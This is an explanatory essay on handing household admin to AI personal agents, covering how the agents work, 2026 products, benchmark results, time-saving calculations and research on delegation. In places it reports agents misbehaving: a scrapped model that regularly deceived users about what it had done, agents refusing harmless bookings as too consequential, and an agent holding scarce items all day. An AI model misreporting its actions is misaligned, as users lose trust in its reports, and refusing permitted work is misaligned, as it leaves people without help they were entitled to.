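# Delegating life administration to AI assistants: the case for and against

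## What life administration is and what AI assistants do with it

Life administration is the unpaid, office-type work of running a personal life or a household, such as making appointments, paying bills, filling in forms, renewing insurance, cancelling subscriptions and answering the school's emails. People mostly fit it around other things. The legal scholar Elizabeth Emens calls it "admin" and, in a 2015 law review article of that name, described this office-type work as part managerial and part secretarial. Her examples include paperwork, grocery lists, coordinating schedules, and medical and benefits matters. A reviewer of the article in the online law journal Jotwell distinguished admin from chores such as washing the dishes, and from hobbies, since people rarely do admin for its own sake.

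Emens's distinction between secretarial and managerial work matters for delegation. Filling in a benefits form is secretarial work, while managerial work includes knowing that the form exists, that it is due on Friday and that the household may no longer qualify this year. Software that fills in forms on request takes over some of the secretarial work but leaves the managerial work to the person.

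Emens also argued that admin falls disproportionately on women, including in couples where both partners work outside the home and want an equal split. Official statistics show women doing more of it too, though they measure admin badly. In the American Time Use Survey, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks people to account for the whole of the previous day. The nearest category is "household management", which covers household finances, planning, mail and email. In recent years, people aged 15 and over have spent an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it, with women spending more than men. Most people report none on a given day, so those who do report some spend much longer than the average.

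That average is best read as a minimum, because the bureau counts phone calls, banking and dealings with government offices under other headings. Except for childcare, it also records only one main activity at a time, so when a parent rebooks a vaccination while cooking dinner, it records only the cooking. It does not record the effort of keeping a deadline in mind for three weeks.

Proposals to hand this work to software go back at least to 1994, when Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab published *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. Her agents learned by watching how a user sorted mail or answered meeting requests, and attached a confidence level to each prediction. The user set two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold the agent made a suggestion, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it acted alone. In a public debate with Maes in 1997, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist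 at the University of Maryland, argued that people should keep direct control. He wanted interfaces that show users their options, let them act with predictable results, and leave them responsible for those results. In the 2010s, startups such as x.ai and Clara Labs sold assistants that arranged meetings by email under a human-sounding name, while staff behind the scenes read and corrected some of the messages. More recently, Meta also used people to support an AI agent. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* describes an internal experiment in which human contractors handled calls for the agent. Meta rolled it back after employees raised privacy concerns.

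### How a personal agent works

A personal agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps on a person's behalf, using that person's accounts and tools. It is built around a large language model, the same kind of text-generating system that runs a chatbot. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* that a chatbot exchanges information with its user, while an agent also changes things in the outside world. They describe the agent as repeating a loop of thinking, acting and observing until it reaches the goal or gives up.

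Suppose someone has a dental check-up on Tuesday at ten, and a work meeting has just been scheduled for the same time. They might tell the agent, "Move my dentist appointment to another morning this month." That request leaves out nearly everything a human secretary would need to know, including which dentist it is, which mornings are free, and whether a different dentist at the same practice would do.

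The assistant fills some of the gaps from stored memory. The model itself doesn't remember last month's conversation, so the product saves notes as text, such as the name of the dental practice or a preference for early slots, and adds the relevant ones to the model's input when a new task begins. If the person has changed dentists since the note was saved, the agent starts the task with the wrong practice.

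The model then writes a plan: find the appointment, read the practice's cancellation terms, list the free mornings, look for open slots, ask, book, update the calendar. It carries out the plan through tool calls, which are short structured requests, such as a search of the calendar between two dates. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result as text, which the model reads before it writes the next request. If the calendar search turns up two different dentists, the model has to change the plan. If the practice has an online booking page, the agent opens a browser, signs in and reads the available times. If the practice takes changes only by email, the agent drafts a message and waits for an answer, which may take a day.

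So far the agent has mostly been reading. At the approval step, it stops and proposes moving the appointment to Thursday at 8:30, with the same dentist and no fee, and giving the Tuesday slot back to the practice. This is a sensible place to stop because the next action is hard to undo. The person can easily delete a calendar hold, but may not be able to get the Tuesday slot back once the practice has given it to another patient.

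After changing a booking, the assistant sends the person a report, such as a message that the appointment has moved. The same model that did the work writes the report, which is often all the person looks at, and it can be false. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), OpenAI announced the day before it launched its Dots agents that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

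Unlike a one-off request, a standing instruction such as "Keep my check-ups six months apart" lets the agent act later without being asked again. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example of an agent that watches an internet bill, flags a price rise and looks for a better deal. Such an agent starts to take on some of what Emens calls managerial work, because the person no longer has to notice the problem first.

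### What is on sale in December 2026

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements, budgeting and programming among the tasks the company named. Individuals first needed the $100-a-month Pro plan. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, and extended it to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

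OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises assistants, called dots, that "find ways to help before you ask". In the company's examples, a dot catches an unexpected increase in an internet bill, watches for apartments that fit a budget, and helps rearrange volunteers' clashing shifts. It also notices that a television bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. These are the vendor's own illustrations and include no success rates. Still, they show that OpenAI thinks people want help with tasks that require keeping watch, such as monitoring an internet bill, which people do badly.

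A dot's reach depends largely on what its owner connects to it. According to TechSpot, each dot runs on its own cloud computer with its own browser, and OpenAI's plugins can link it to more than 4,000 apps. Users can also give it access to their own laptop. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that a dot can sign in to websites through a password manager, and that a new activity view lets the user watch, stop or redirect its background work. OpenAI says that when a dot does research nobody asked for, it uses read-only tools, which cannot send messages, alter connected apps or control a browser. It also says that any follow-up action faces separate checks, purchases need the user's approval, and users must change passwords themselves.

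Early reviews from technology reporters are positive. Ortiz, who had rarely found an agent helpful before, set one up on a phone and began receiving useful observations without typing anything more. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer had a dot decline a radio invitation that clashed with his calendar. It also helped him complete paperwork for an insurance broker, tracking down the lease and looking up other details in budget files and on city websites. Short forms that need information from several places are a common kind of admin.

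Meta's Muse is free and meant for consumers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said the company plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions. Forlini calls Muse popular, but neither Forlini nor Ortiz gives user numbers for it or for Dots. Instinct, the third agent in this coverage, comes from a startup. It is also meant for personal use, and people reach it by messaging.

Running costs affect what a subscriber gets. OpenAI has described Dots as "compute-heavy", and in November it began sending different tasks to different models, some much cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra, the model Dots launched with. Forlini reported that, by OpenAI's own measure, the newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the more challenging everyday tasks. Two requests to the same dot may therefore run on different models, so a test score for any one model is only a rough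 guide to how the product performs.

### What people use agents for

The best evidence on personal use comes from usage logs at Perplexity, an AI search company whose browser, Comet, has an agent built in. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at the company, used data from July to October 2025 to classify every request made by a random sample of 100,000 agent users. Personal use accounted for 55% of requests, professional use for 30% and education for 16%.

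Personal use is much wider than life administration, though. It includes, for example, having the agent build a playlist. Help with course exercises was the largest single task in the data, at 9%. Shopping for goods made up 9% of requests and managing online accounts 7%. Calendar and email management, which most people would expect to be an assistant's first tasks, are not among the categories the paper lists at more than 5% each.

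Another result suggests that admin is hard to automate partly because requests are spread across many websites. The five most-used websites accounted for 97% of requests for music, but only 35% for shopping for services and 28% for account management. A developer can build a reliable connection to five music sites, but an agent doing admin has to cope with whatever it finds on the separate websites of the dentist, the water company, the council and the summer camp.

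These users were not typical. People who got Comet on its first day, when it was open to subscribers on a $200-a-month plan and selected users from a waiting list, made nine times as many agent requests on average as those who joined at general release. Five occupational groups, mostly in knowledge work, made up over 70% of the people who used the agent, and the largest group, digital technology workers, made up 28%. Use was also higher in countries with higher incomes and more years of schooling. People who have to deal with a lot of benefits paperwork are probably underrepresented here, and may have more admin to hand over than the users studied.

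Newcomers also behave differently from enthusiasts. None of the participants in the user tests for *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) had used an AI agent before. Many were unsure what the agents could do, how much detail to put in a request, and what to do while the agent ran. They also praised the agents even when a task failed, which the researchers thought might partly reflect novelty.

More recent usage studies have concentrated on work. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) again uses Perplexity's data, this time to study how agents speed up and change office tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) draws on logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and warns that OpenAI's own staff, who have no usage limits, do not represent a typical organisation. The 2025 split between personal and professional use predates every product described above, and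 free agents may have shifted it a long way since.

### How often agents finish the task

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. The newest one for everyday requests on live websites is *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026). It tested 23 combinations of model, software and settings on 77 tasks, such as comparing products, planning a trip or finding a flat to rent. Each task has conditions for success that are fixed in advance, but no fixed answer. In the rental task, an agent may recommend any properties, provided that the costs are added correctly, stay under the limit and match the listing pages. An automated judge scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, and a task passes only if the weighted total reaches 85% and no part scores below 3.

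Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both from Anthropic, tied for first, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (55%). Across all 1,771 runs, including those with cheaper models, 32% passed. The table shows pass rates in percent for six of the models at the high-effort setting, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Model | All (77) | Look up (16) | Compare (25) | Plan (12) | Analyse (11) | Produce a document or tool (13) |
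|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55 | 50 | 48 | 58 | 55 | 69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55 | 44 | 48 | 67 | 55 | 69 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49 | 50 | 44 | 58 | 55 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 50 | 36 | 58 | 36 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 48 | 50 | 32 | 50 | 45 | 77 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25 | 31 | 8 | 33 | 9 | 54 |

Small differences in the table mean little. Fable leads Opus in planning by only one task out of twelve, for example. The gap between the best models and the cheap one is more meaningful, and so are the low scores on comparison, where even the top models fail more often than they pass. Those scores matter for life administration because choosing an insurer or a broadband contract involves comparing options.

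The better models tend to fail only partially, which makes their failures easy to miss. In one task, a user who plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it to holidaymakers asks for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible but never looked up whether local rules allow such rentals. If they don't, the market hardly matters. More often, the model found the important fact but left it out of what it delivered or buried it. Huang and colleagues counted 9.0 such lapses per 100 scored parts in the high-scoring group, compared with 7.5 cases where the model had not looked into the need at all. In the dentist example, a similar lapse would be reading about a late-cancellation fee on the booking page and omitting it from the request for approval.

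Results also go out of date. When the researchers re-scored one fixed set of answers against the live web, the average score fell from 69% to 63% after 20 days and to 61% after 30, because prices and availability had changed. A person who waits a month to use an agent's shortlist of flats is working from worse information than the agent had.

These figures don't directly predict how well an assistant would handle someone's own errands, for three reasons. First, the leading models ran inside Claude Code and Codex, which are tools for programmers, and the surrounding software greatly affects the results. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% of tasks in Codex but 13% in a rival program. Second, OpenAI has since released newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Third, the tasks end in a recommendation, a plan or a document, not in an action such as moving an appointment.

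OpenAI reports much higher scores on its own test, *LifeVal*, which covers everyday tasks from finding childcare to managing finances and government paperwork. To design it, the company drew on time-use surveys and asked 3,995 people where they would most want an assistant's help, according to 杨's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews. GPT-6 Astra scores 80.6% on the test's 169 tasks, up from 49.3% for the older GPT-5.2, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026). GPT-5.6 had already scored 80.0%.

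The same GPT-6 Astra passes 49% of EverydayBench. The two benchmarks use different tasks and score them differently. LifeVal reports an average reward, so a half-finished task can add to the score, whereas EverydayBench counts only tasks that are passed. The stricter count is usually more useful for life administration, since an office will send back a benefits form with one wrong field. OpenAI also used LifeVal over the past year to decide what to improve in its models. It has not released the full task set, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or run other companies' models on it.

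Bookings, purchases and applications are more central to life administration, and the evidence on them is older. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested agents on 153 tasks across 144 live websites, including buying things, making appointments and submitting job applications. The agents used the real sites, but the researchers' software blocked the final request, such as the one placing an order, so that the researchers could check its contents without buying anything. The best of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Developers have since replaced those models with considerably stronger ones, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

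The reasons for these failures may still apply after the scores are out of date. Some agents stopped before the final step or refused harmless requests because the action seemed consequential, a problem that better training can reduce. Others ran into the systems websites use to keep out automated visitors. Zhang and colleagues had already excluded sites that require a code sent by phone or a government ID, as many banks and public offices do. Some companies deliberately block agents. TechSpot reported that Amazon has blocked Muse's attempts to shop there, saying the agent did not identify itself properly, and is working to block agents from OpenAI and Google.

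## What a person can gain by handing it over

People who recommend giving life administration to an agent usually claim that it saves time, gets things done that the person would otherwise have missed, and frees attention for other things. Most of the evidence predates these agents and comes from studies of people who got some other kind of help, such as a cleaner, a tax preparer or an early pay packet. How well it supports each claim depends partly on how closely an agent's help resembles the help studied.

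### Saving time

"Buying time promotes happiness" (2017), by Ashley Whillans and colleagues, is the best-known study of the subject. Its main experiment had only 60 participants, all working adults in Vancouver, who received 40 Canadian dollars on each of two consecutive weekends (Whillans and West, *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor*, 2022). They had to spend the money on saving time one weekend and on a material purchase for themselves the other. Some paid for cleaning and one hired a neighbour's boy to run errands, while the material purchases included clothes, a board game and wine (Whillans and Elizabeth Dunn, *Want to be happier?*, Los Angeles Times, 2017). Participants reported better moods and less stress after saving time than after buying things. Whillans's dissertation on the same work, *Exchanging cents for seconds* (2017), attributes part of the benefit to people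 feeling less time pressure, and shows that guilt can undermine the benefit. This is a guess, but people may feel less guilty about giving a chore to software than to a cleaner.

Survey results are consistent with the experiment. *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age* reports that people who pay for help with tasks they dislike report greater life satisfaction, even after controlling for income, age and gender. The 2017 paper combined six studies with more than 4,000 respondents and found no sign that the link depended on income, although Whillans and colleagues had not designed the studies to test that. Yet when the researchers asked 98 working adults how they would spend a $40 windfall, only 2% named something that would save them time, according to Medical Xpress' *Using money to buy time linked to increased happiness* (2017).

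Whillans and Colin West later tested the idea on people with far less money and did not find the same benefit. They recruited working mothers in Kibera, a poor settlement near Nairobi where women typically do 36 hours of unpaid work a week on top of 42 hours of paid work. For three weeks, some of the women received vouchers for cooking or cleaning services, some received cash of the same value and the rest received nothing. Women who got vouchers reported a much larger drop in unpaid work than women who got cash. But among the 1,070 who finished the study, well-being, stress and conflict at home improved by about the same amount in every group, including the one that received nothing. For well-being, the data were 41 times more likely if the type of help made no difference than if it did. The Vancouver experiment had no weekend without a purchase, so it could not have shown whether people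 would have improved anyway.

Both studies concern chores. An agent also differs from a laundry service in that its user has to explain each task and check the result, which reduces the time saved. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has 20 admin tasks a month that take 15 minutes each, or 300 minutes in total. That is ten minutes a day, which is plausible because household management averages a little under 15 in the American Time Use Survey. Each task takes 2 minutes to explain and 3 minutes to check, so supervision takes 100 minutes. If the agent gets 5% of the tasks wrong, it makes one error a month, and the person spends 60 minutes fixing it, perhaps on the phone to an insurer. The net saving is 300 − 100 − 60 = 140 minutes. On a $20 monthly subscription bought only for this purpose, each hour saved costs about $8.60.

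Delegation stops saving time when repairing errors takes as long as the time saved after supervision. Each task frees 15 − 5 = 10 minutes and each error takes 60 minutes to repair, so the break-even error rate is 10/60, or about 17%. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption varies and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption changed | Net saving per month (minutes) | Error rate at which the gain vanishes |
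|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 17% |
| Each task takes 10 minutes by hand | 40 | 8% |
| Checking takes 6 minutes | 80 | 12% |
| Repairing an error takes 2 hours | 80 | 8% |
| A standing instruction removes the need to instruct | 180 | 20% |

Short tasks are poor candidates, since supervising them takes nearly as long as doing them. The 5% error rate assumed in the table also looks generous, because the best agents fail about 45% of the tasks in EverydayBench. At that failure rate, if each failure used up an hour, this person would lose 340 minutes a month by delegating.

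But a failure that the person notices at the check takes much less time to fix than one that has already gone through, because they can do the task by hand in 15 minutes. Suppose the agent fails nine of the 20 tasks, and the person catches eight of those and misses one. The repairs then take 8 × 15 + 60 = 180 minutes, which leaves 20 minutes of the monthly saving. One more missed error would turn that into a loss. EverydayBench tasks are probably harder than most renewals and bookings, so real error rates may be much lower. Anyone trying an agent could learn more from counting the errors they missed in the first month than from a benchmark score.

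The sums leave out the hours it takes to connect accounts at the start, and they treat all minutes alike, though an agent that waits in a queue for a cancelled appointment spares its user more annoyance than one that saves 15 minutes of typing. People may also accept a slightly worse result to avoid the work. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of agents as buyers and negotiators, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect some people to use agents even when the decisions are no better or are worse, because they take so much less effort.

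### Getting done what would otherwise be missed

The balance counts only tasks that the person would have done anyway. Some of the most valuable admin never gets done, such as claiming a benefit or asking for a refund. Simple automation, such as automatic bill payment, already keeps some tasks from being missed, but applications and claims are harder to automate because they differ from case to case.

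Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan study why people fail to get public services meant for them. *Administrative Burden* (Herd and Moynihan, 2018) divides the burden of dealing with the state into three kinds of cost. Learning costs come from finding out that a programme exists and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs come from the forms, documents and rules. Psychological costs are the stress, stigma and loss of autonomy. An AI agent could reduce the learning and compliance costs by searching for programmes and filling in forms. It is less clear whether it would spare anyone the stress, since the person still has to wait for the decision and answer for what the form says.

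These burdens seem to keep many people from claiming benefits. Herd and Moynihan report that almost everyone eligible for Social Security pensions and Medicare, the American health insurance for older people, receives them. Participation is much lower in programmes that test income or assets. About 65% of eligible people receive food stamps, 50 to 70% are on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and 40 to 60% receive Supplemental Security Income, which supports disabled and older people with little money. These estimates are at least eight years old, and paperwork does not explain the whole gap, because some people don't want the benefit or expect too little from it to bother. Even so, an assistant that got a family onto one of these programmes would be worth far more to that family than 140 minutes a month.

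The strongest evidence that help with a form can change people's outcomes comes from an experiment that began in 2008 at H&R Block, an American tax preparation company. To apply for federal college aid, students have to submit a form called the FAFSA, which then had eight pages and more than 100 questions. Eric Bettinger and colleagues published the main results in 2012, and Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for H&R Block's College Financial Aid Application Assistance* (2020) describes the design and the later follow-up.

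The experiment ran in 156 tax offices across most of Ohio and around Charlotte, North Carolina. It was open to families with incomes under $45,000 and a member at or near college age who had no bachelor's degree. Once such a family had finished its taxes, a random draw placed that member in one of three groups:

- **Help with the form.** Software copied most of the answers from the tax return, and the tax preparer asked for the rest in an interview of about ten minutes. The family then saw an estimate of its aid and of the net tuition at four nearby public colleges. The preparer offered to submit the form, and a call centre phoned later for any missing answers.
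- **Information only.** The family saw the same estimates but got no help with the form.
- **A brochure.** The family got general information about college costs and aid.

The main results cover about 1,045 final-year school students and recent school graduates who still depended on their parents. Of those who got help, 42.3% enrolled in college the following year, compared with 34.2% of those who got the brochure. The share enrolled for two consecutive years was also higher with help, at 36.0% compared with 28.0%. Information alone had no significant effect on the main outcomes. The help cost about $97 per participant and brought in an average of $402 more in federal aid.

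The effects were much smaller for adults aged 24 to 30, and the long-term effects are uncertain. After about ten years, 21.6% of the young people who got help had completed a degree, compared with 18.9% of the brochure group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers could trace outcomes for only about three-quarters of the participants, though the share was nearly the same in both groups.

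The most useful finding for someone choosing an assistant is that even personal estimates made little difference to families in the information group. A chatbot that works out what a family could claim, then leaves the family to apply, offers roughly the same help. An agent that already has the tax records, fills in the form and asks only about the gaps is much closer to what the successful group received.

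The comparison has limits. The tax preparer raised the subject without being asked, and the family had already brought its papers to the office. An agent raises such subjects only if somebody has set it up to look for them and given it the records. The preparer was also trained and worked on one known form with software built for it, whereas a general agent handles hundreds of forms and often fails on them. Congress has since shortened the FAFSA, so the same help with it would probably have a smaller effect today.

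Herd and Moynihan argue that administrative burdens result from political and administrative decisions, and that governments can often take on the work themselves. They estimate that the US tax authority already holds enough data to calculate the tax bill for about 40% of taxpayers, who would then only have to confirm it. California tried this from 2005 with its ReadyReturn programme, and users liked it. Intuit, which sells the tax program TurboTax, spent heavily to stop the idea from spreading. A personal agent does some of the paperwork for its owner without reducing what the government requires. If enough voters have one, agencies may face less pressure to simplify their forms, and people without an agent will still have to complete them alone.

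### Freeing attention

Forgetting a form costs money, but even a remembered form can be a nuisance because it keeps coming to mind. The claim that delegation frees attention draws much of its appeal from *Scarcity*, a 2013 book by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir, who argued that being short of something, such as money or time, changes how anyone thinks. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026) describes two parts of the theory. The first is a "bandwidth tax", in which scarcity loads the mind and leaves less capacity for everything else. The second is tunnelling, in which people concentrate on the scarce thing and neglect other information, such as the interest rate on a loan. If the theory is right, taking admin away from an overloaded person would free mental capacity as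 well as time. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead similarly thought that people gain from operations they can perform without thinking.

The evidence for tunnelling has weakened badly. It comes mainly from a 2012 paper by Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir. In one of its central experiments, people played Angry Blueberries, a computer game in which they fired blueberries at targets. "Rich" players had 15 shots per level and "poor" players had three, and some players in each group could borrow shots from later levels at 100% interest. The poor players aimed for longer and scored more points per shot, which the researchers took as a sign of greater focus. They also borrowed a larger share of their budget and did worse as a result, which suggested that they were neglecting the interest rate.

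In their re-analysis, tho Pesch and colleagues attribute both results to the rules of the game. Targets disappear when hit, so later shots on a level earn less, and only the rich players had later shots. On the first three shots of each level, which everyone had, the poor players did not score significantly more. The original experiment was too small to be conclusive, but a large replication by the original team, which tho Pesch and colleagues also re-analysed, showed no meaningful difference. Players could borrow only after running out of shots, which happened to the poor on 45% of levels and to the rich on 2%. When they could borrow, the poor declined 31% of the time, while the rich always borrowed.

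The bandwidth tax has fared better, though not well. In an influential 2013 study, Anandi Mani and colleagues asked people to think about hypothetical money problems. When the problems were more severe, people with low incomes did worse on tests of reasoning and self-control, while people with higher incomes did not. Later studies disagree. Szecsi, Bognar and Szaszi (2025), in *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance of the poor*, cite a review of 13 such experiments in which the average effect was close to zero and the results varied widely. They then ran a much larger experiment, showing 4,280 people in Hungary either phrases such as "unpaid bills" or neutral phrases before a test of sustained attention. The money phrases did not harm poorer people's performance more than richer people's. But the phrases made people think about scarcity without making them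 worry, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who really have unpaid bills. *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value* reports replications of 20 studies of the psychology of scarcity, some of which succeeded strongly while others clearly failed.

A workplace experiment offers better support. For *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024) hired 408 low-income men in rural Odisha, India, to stitch leaf plates for two weeks, all at the same rate per plate. Four days before the end, some received the money they had earned so far, while the others received everything on the last day. The men paid early quickly repaid loans and bought household goods, and from the next day they produced about 7% more than the others. They also seemed to make fewer careless mistakes, measured by the holes left by removed stitches,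 although that result was clear only among the poorer workers. When the researchers raised the rate per plate instead, output rose but the number of mistakes did not change, which suggests the cash improved the men's attention and did not merely make them try harder.

Kaur and colleagues give some reason to believe that money worries use up attention, but none of these experiments tested paperwork. The men in Odisha worked better after paying off their debts, and no one had organised their affairs for them. An agent that reminds its owner about a bill the owner can't pay leaves the worry in place and may make it worse. One that secures a benefit or a refund could do some of what the early wages did. Agents also take up attention, since every approval step interrupts someone. Twenty requests a month may take less attention than 20 tasks, but they still take some. Of the claimed benefits of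 agents, freeing attention so far has the least evidence.

### Who may gain most

People who miss a lot of admin have the most to gain from an agent that catches it. The American Psychiatric Association's criteria for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) include forgetfulness in daily life, and the examples for adults are forgetting to return calls, pay bills and keep appointments. An agent with a standing instruction to watch for deadlines can notice them, which a to-do list leaves to the person. But the person still has to answer the agent's questions, and someone who overlooks a bill may also overlook a request to approve it.

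Disabled people often have more forms to complete and more evidence to supply than other people, and some find typing, reading or phone calls difficult. The low take-up of Supplemental Security Income suggests they could gain a lot from delegating this work. Carers may handle the admin for two or more households. But a personal agent works through its user's own accounts, so a son who manages his mother's pension first needs proper authority over her accounts.

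The college aid experiment is the best evidence that practical help benefits people who are short of money. They also have the least room for an agent's mistakes. In Kaur's study, 66% of the workers said they would struggle to find 1,000 rupees, about four days' wages, in an emergency. A mistimed payment that a richer person would barely notice could leave such a household without money for food.

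There is little direct evidence on whether AI agents help any of these groups. The Perplexity logs come mostly from early adopters in knowledge work, and benchmarks test the software without a user, so they cannot show whether a tired carer would spot an error. The argument that agents would help these groups is based mainly on analogy with human help. A trial like the one at H&R Block, with an agent doing the tax preparer's part, would test that argument properly.

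### Rising standards and crowding

Even when an agent saves time, the person using it may not end up with more free time. In her classic *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan found that decades of new appliances had left American housewives working about as long as before. Washing machines made laundry easier, but families came to expect clean clothes more often. New technology also removed much of the household work done by men, children and servants, such as chopping wood, but left mothers with theirs.

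The same could happen with admin. Someone who used to renew the car insurance without looking may now feel obliged to read a comparison of nine insurers. Shahidi and colleagues predict something similar but regard it as a benefit. They argue that agents make it easier to search and try things, so people will attempt tasks that once didn't seem worth doing.

How much free time a person gains depends on how much more admin they want to do once it gets easier. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT changes what households do online, models this choice. In its model, finishing chores faster is like having more hours in the day, and how people split the extra time between leisure and more chores depends on how readily they substitute one for the other. Much of life administration, such as filing tax returns and renewing passports, comes in fixed amounts, so the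 time saved on it should mostly stay saved. People can always do more comparison shopping, trip planning and messaging, so the gain there may be a cheaper policy or a better holiday rather than free evenings.

Cowan's point about who does the work also applies within couples. Emens found that women do more of the admin. If the same partner sets up the agent, answers its questions and fixes its errors, the household may save time without sharing the work more fairly.

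Some gains also shrink as more people get agents. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. An agent that writes a tailored cover letter at almost no cost helps the first applicant who uses one. Once everyone does, employers receive so many tailored letters that screening costs more and the right candidate becomes harder to find. All the applicants can end up worse off, even though each was sensible to use an agent.

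Things in short supply have the same problem. In October 2026, Mia Sato, a journalist at The Verge, tested Meta's Muse on The RealReal, a luxury resale site where most items are one of a kind. Putting an item in the cart reserves it for 20 minutes. According to Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours*, Sato told Muse to put a brand's ten newest listings in the cart and to add them again whenever the holds expired. Muse did this for much of the day, with short gaps, and bought nothing. It was following her instructions, and nobody has shown that another shopper missed a purchase as a result. But the site's rule had depended on people soon getting tired of renewing holds every 20 minutes. Meta says Muse asks for permission before it buys anything, but that safeguard doesn't cover holds.

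The same could happen with dental appointments, campsites, rented flats and places at a summer camp. An agent that checks for cancellations every minute gets its owner an earlier appointment that somebody else would have had, and if every patient has such an agent, the dentist still has no more appointments than before. Claiming a benefit is different, at least where the law guarantees payment to everyone who qualifies, because one family's application doesn't use up another's. An agent that files a tax return, renews a licence or cancels a subscription is also just as useful when everyone else has one.

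Some effects of wide use would help even people who have no agent. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to lose some of the profit they make from customers who choose badly, for example by picking a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use the phone. If enough customers send an agent that reads the terms, such contracts become less profitable to offer. But firms may respond by making prices harder to compare, so the authors leave the overall effect open.

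Websites are already trying to limit the crowding. The RealReal told The Verge that it would keep admitting outside agents while guarding against automated activity that harms other customers. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, now lets site owners charge automated visitors for access. Shahidi and colleagues compare such charges to a tax on pollution, because they make the person who sends the agent pay for the trouble it causes others. The charges would also have to be subtracted from the value of the 140 minutes.

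## Deciding what to hand over and what needs approval

Only some tasks are worth delegating, so anyone with a personal agent has to decide which tasks to give it and which actions it may take without asking. Both decisions depend partly on taste and partly on what happens when the agent gets something wrong.

### What people say they would delegate

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 about 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, which gave 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The researchers scored answers from 0 ("none") through 2 ("a moderate amount") to 4 ("the entire amount").

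| Area | Mean preference (0 to 4) | Two of the five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking travel, making a packing list |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages, scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language, coding |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes, watching for gas leaks or fires |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Managing subscriptions, budgeting |
| Workplace | 1.96 | Claiming expenses, applying for jobs |
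| Physical health | 1.95 | Tracking medication, interpreting symptoms |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing, editing video |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Journaling, finding ways to cope with stress |

People mostly wanted to share the work. They chose to hand over the entire task in 15% of ratings and none of it in 16%. Apart from mental health, the averages for each area are within half a point of each other, so they are a weak guide to any particular task. They also combine very different tasks. None of the five finance tasks is paying a bill, so the finance average of 2.07 is weak evidence of how people would feel about an agent spending their money. Each task received fewer than 60 ratings on average, too few to rank the individual tasks.

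Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation a person wanted. With the area, the person's background and their other ratings held constant, each extra point of trust (on a five-point scale) was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation, which is as large as the gap between travel and creative work. People also wanted more automation if they were happy for AI to lead a joint team (0.20 per point), had used AI for the task before (0.16), or expected it to save them money (0.07 per point). Those who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted less (0.08 per point). These are associations, and some of the causation may run the other way. A person who already likes the idea of handing over a task may report more trust in the agent for that reason.

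People worried about privacy most in mental health and personal finance. Surprisingly, those who worried more about privacy in a task did not want less automation of it once the other factors were held constant, with an estimated effect of almost exactly zero. Wheeler and colleagues take this to mean that people weigh privacy alongside other things rather than treating it as a veto. Another possible explanation is that people who worry about their data trust the agent less, so the trust rating already captures the effect. The survey also didn't require anyone to hand over a bank password, so people might be more cautious in practice.

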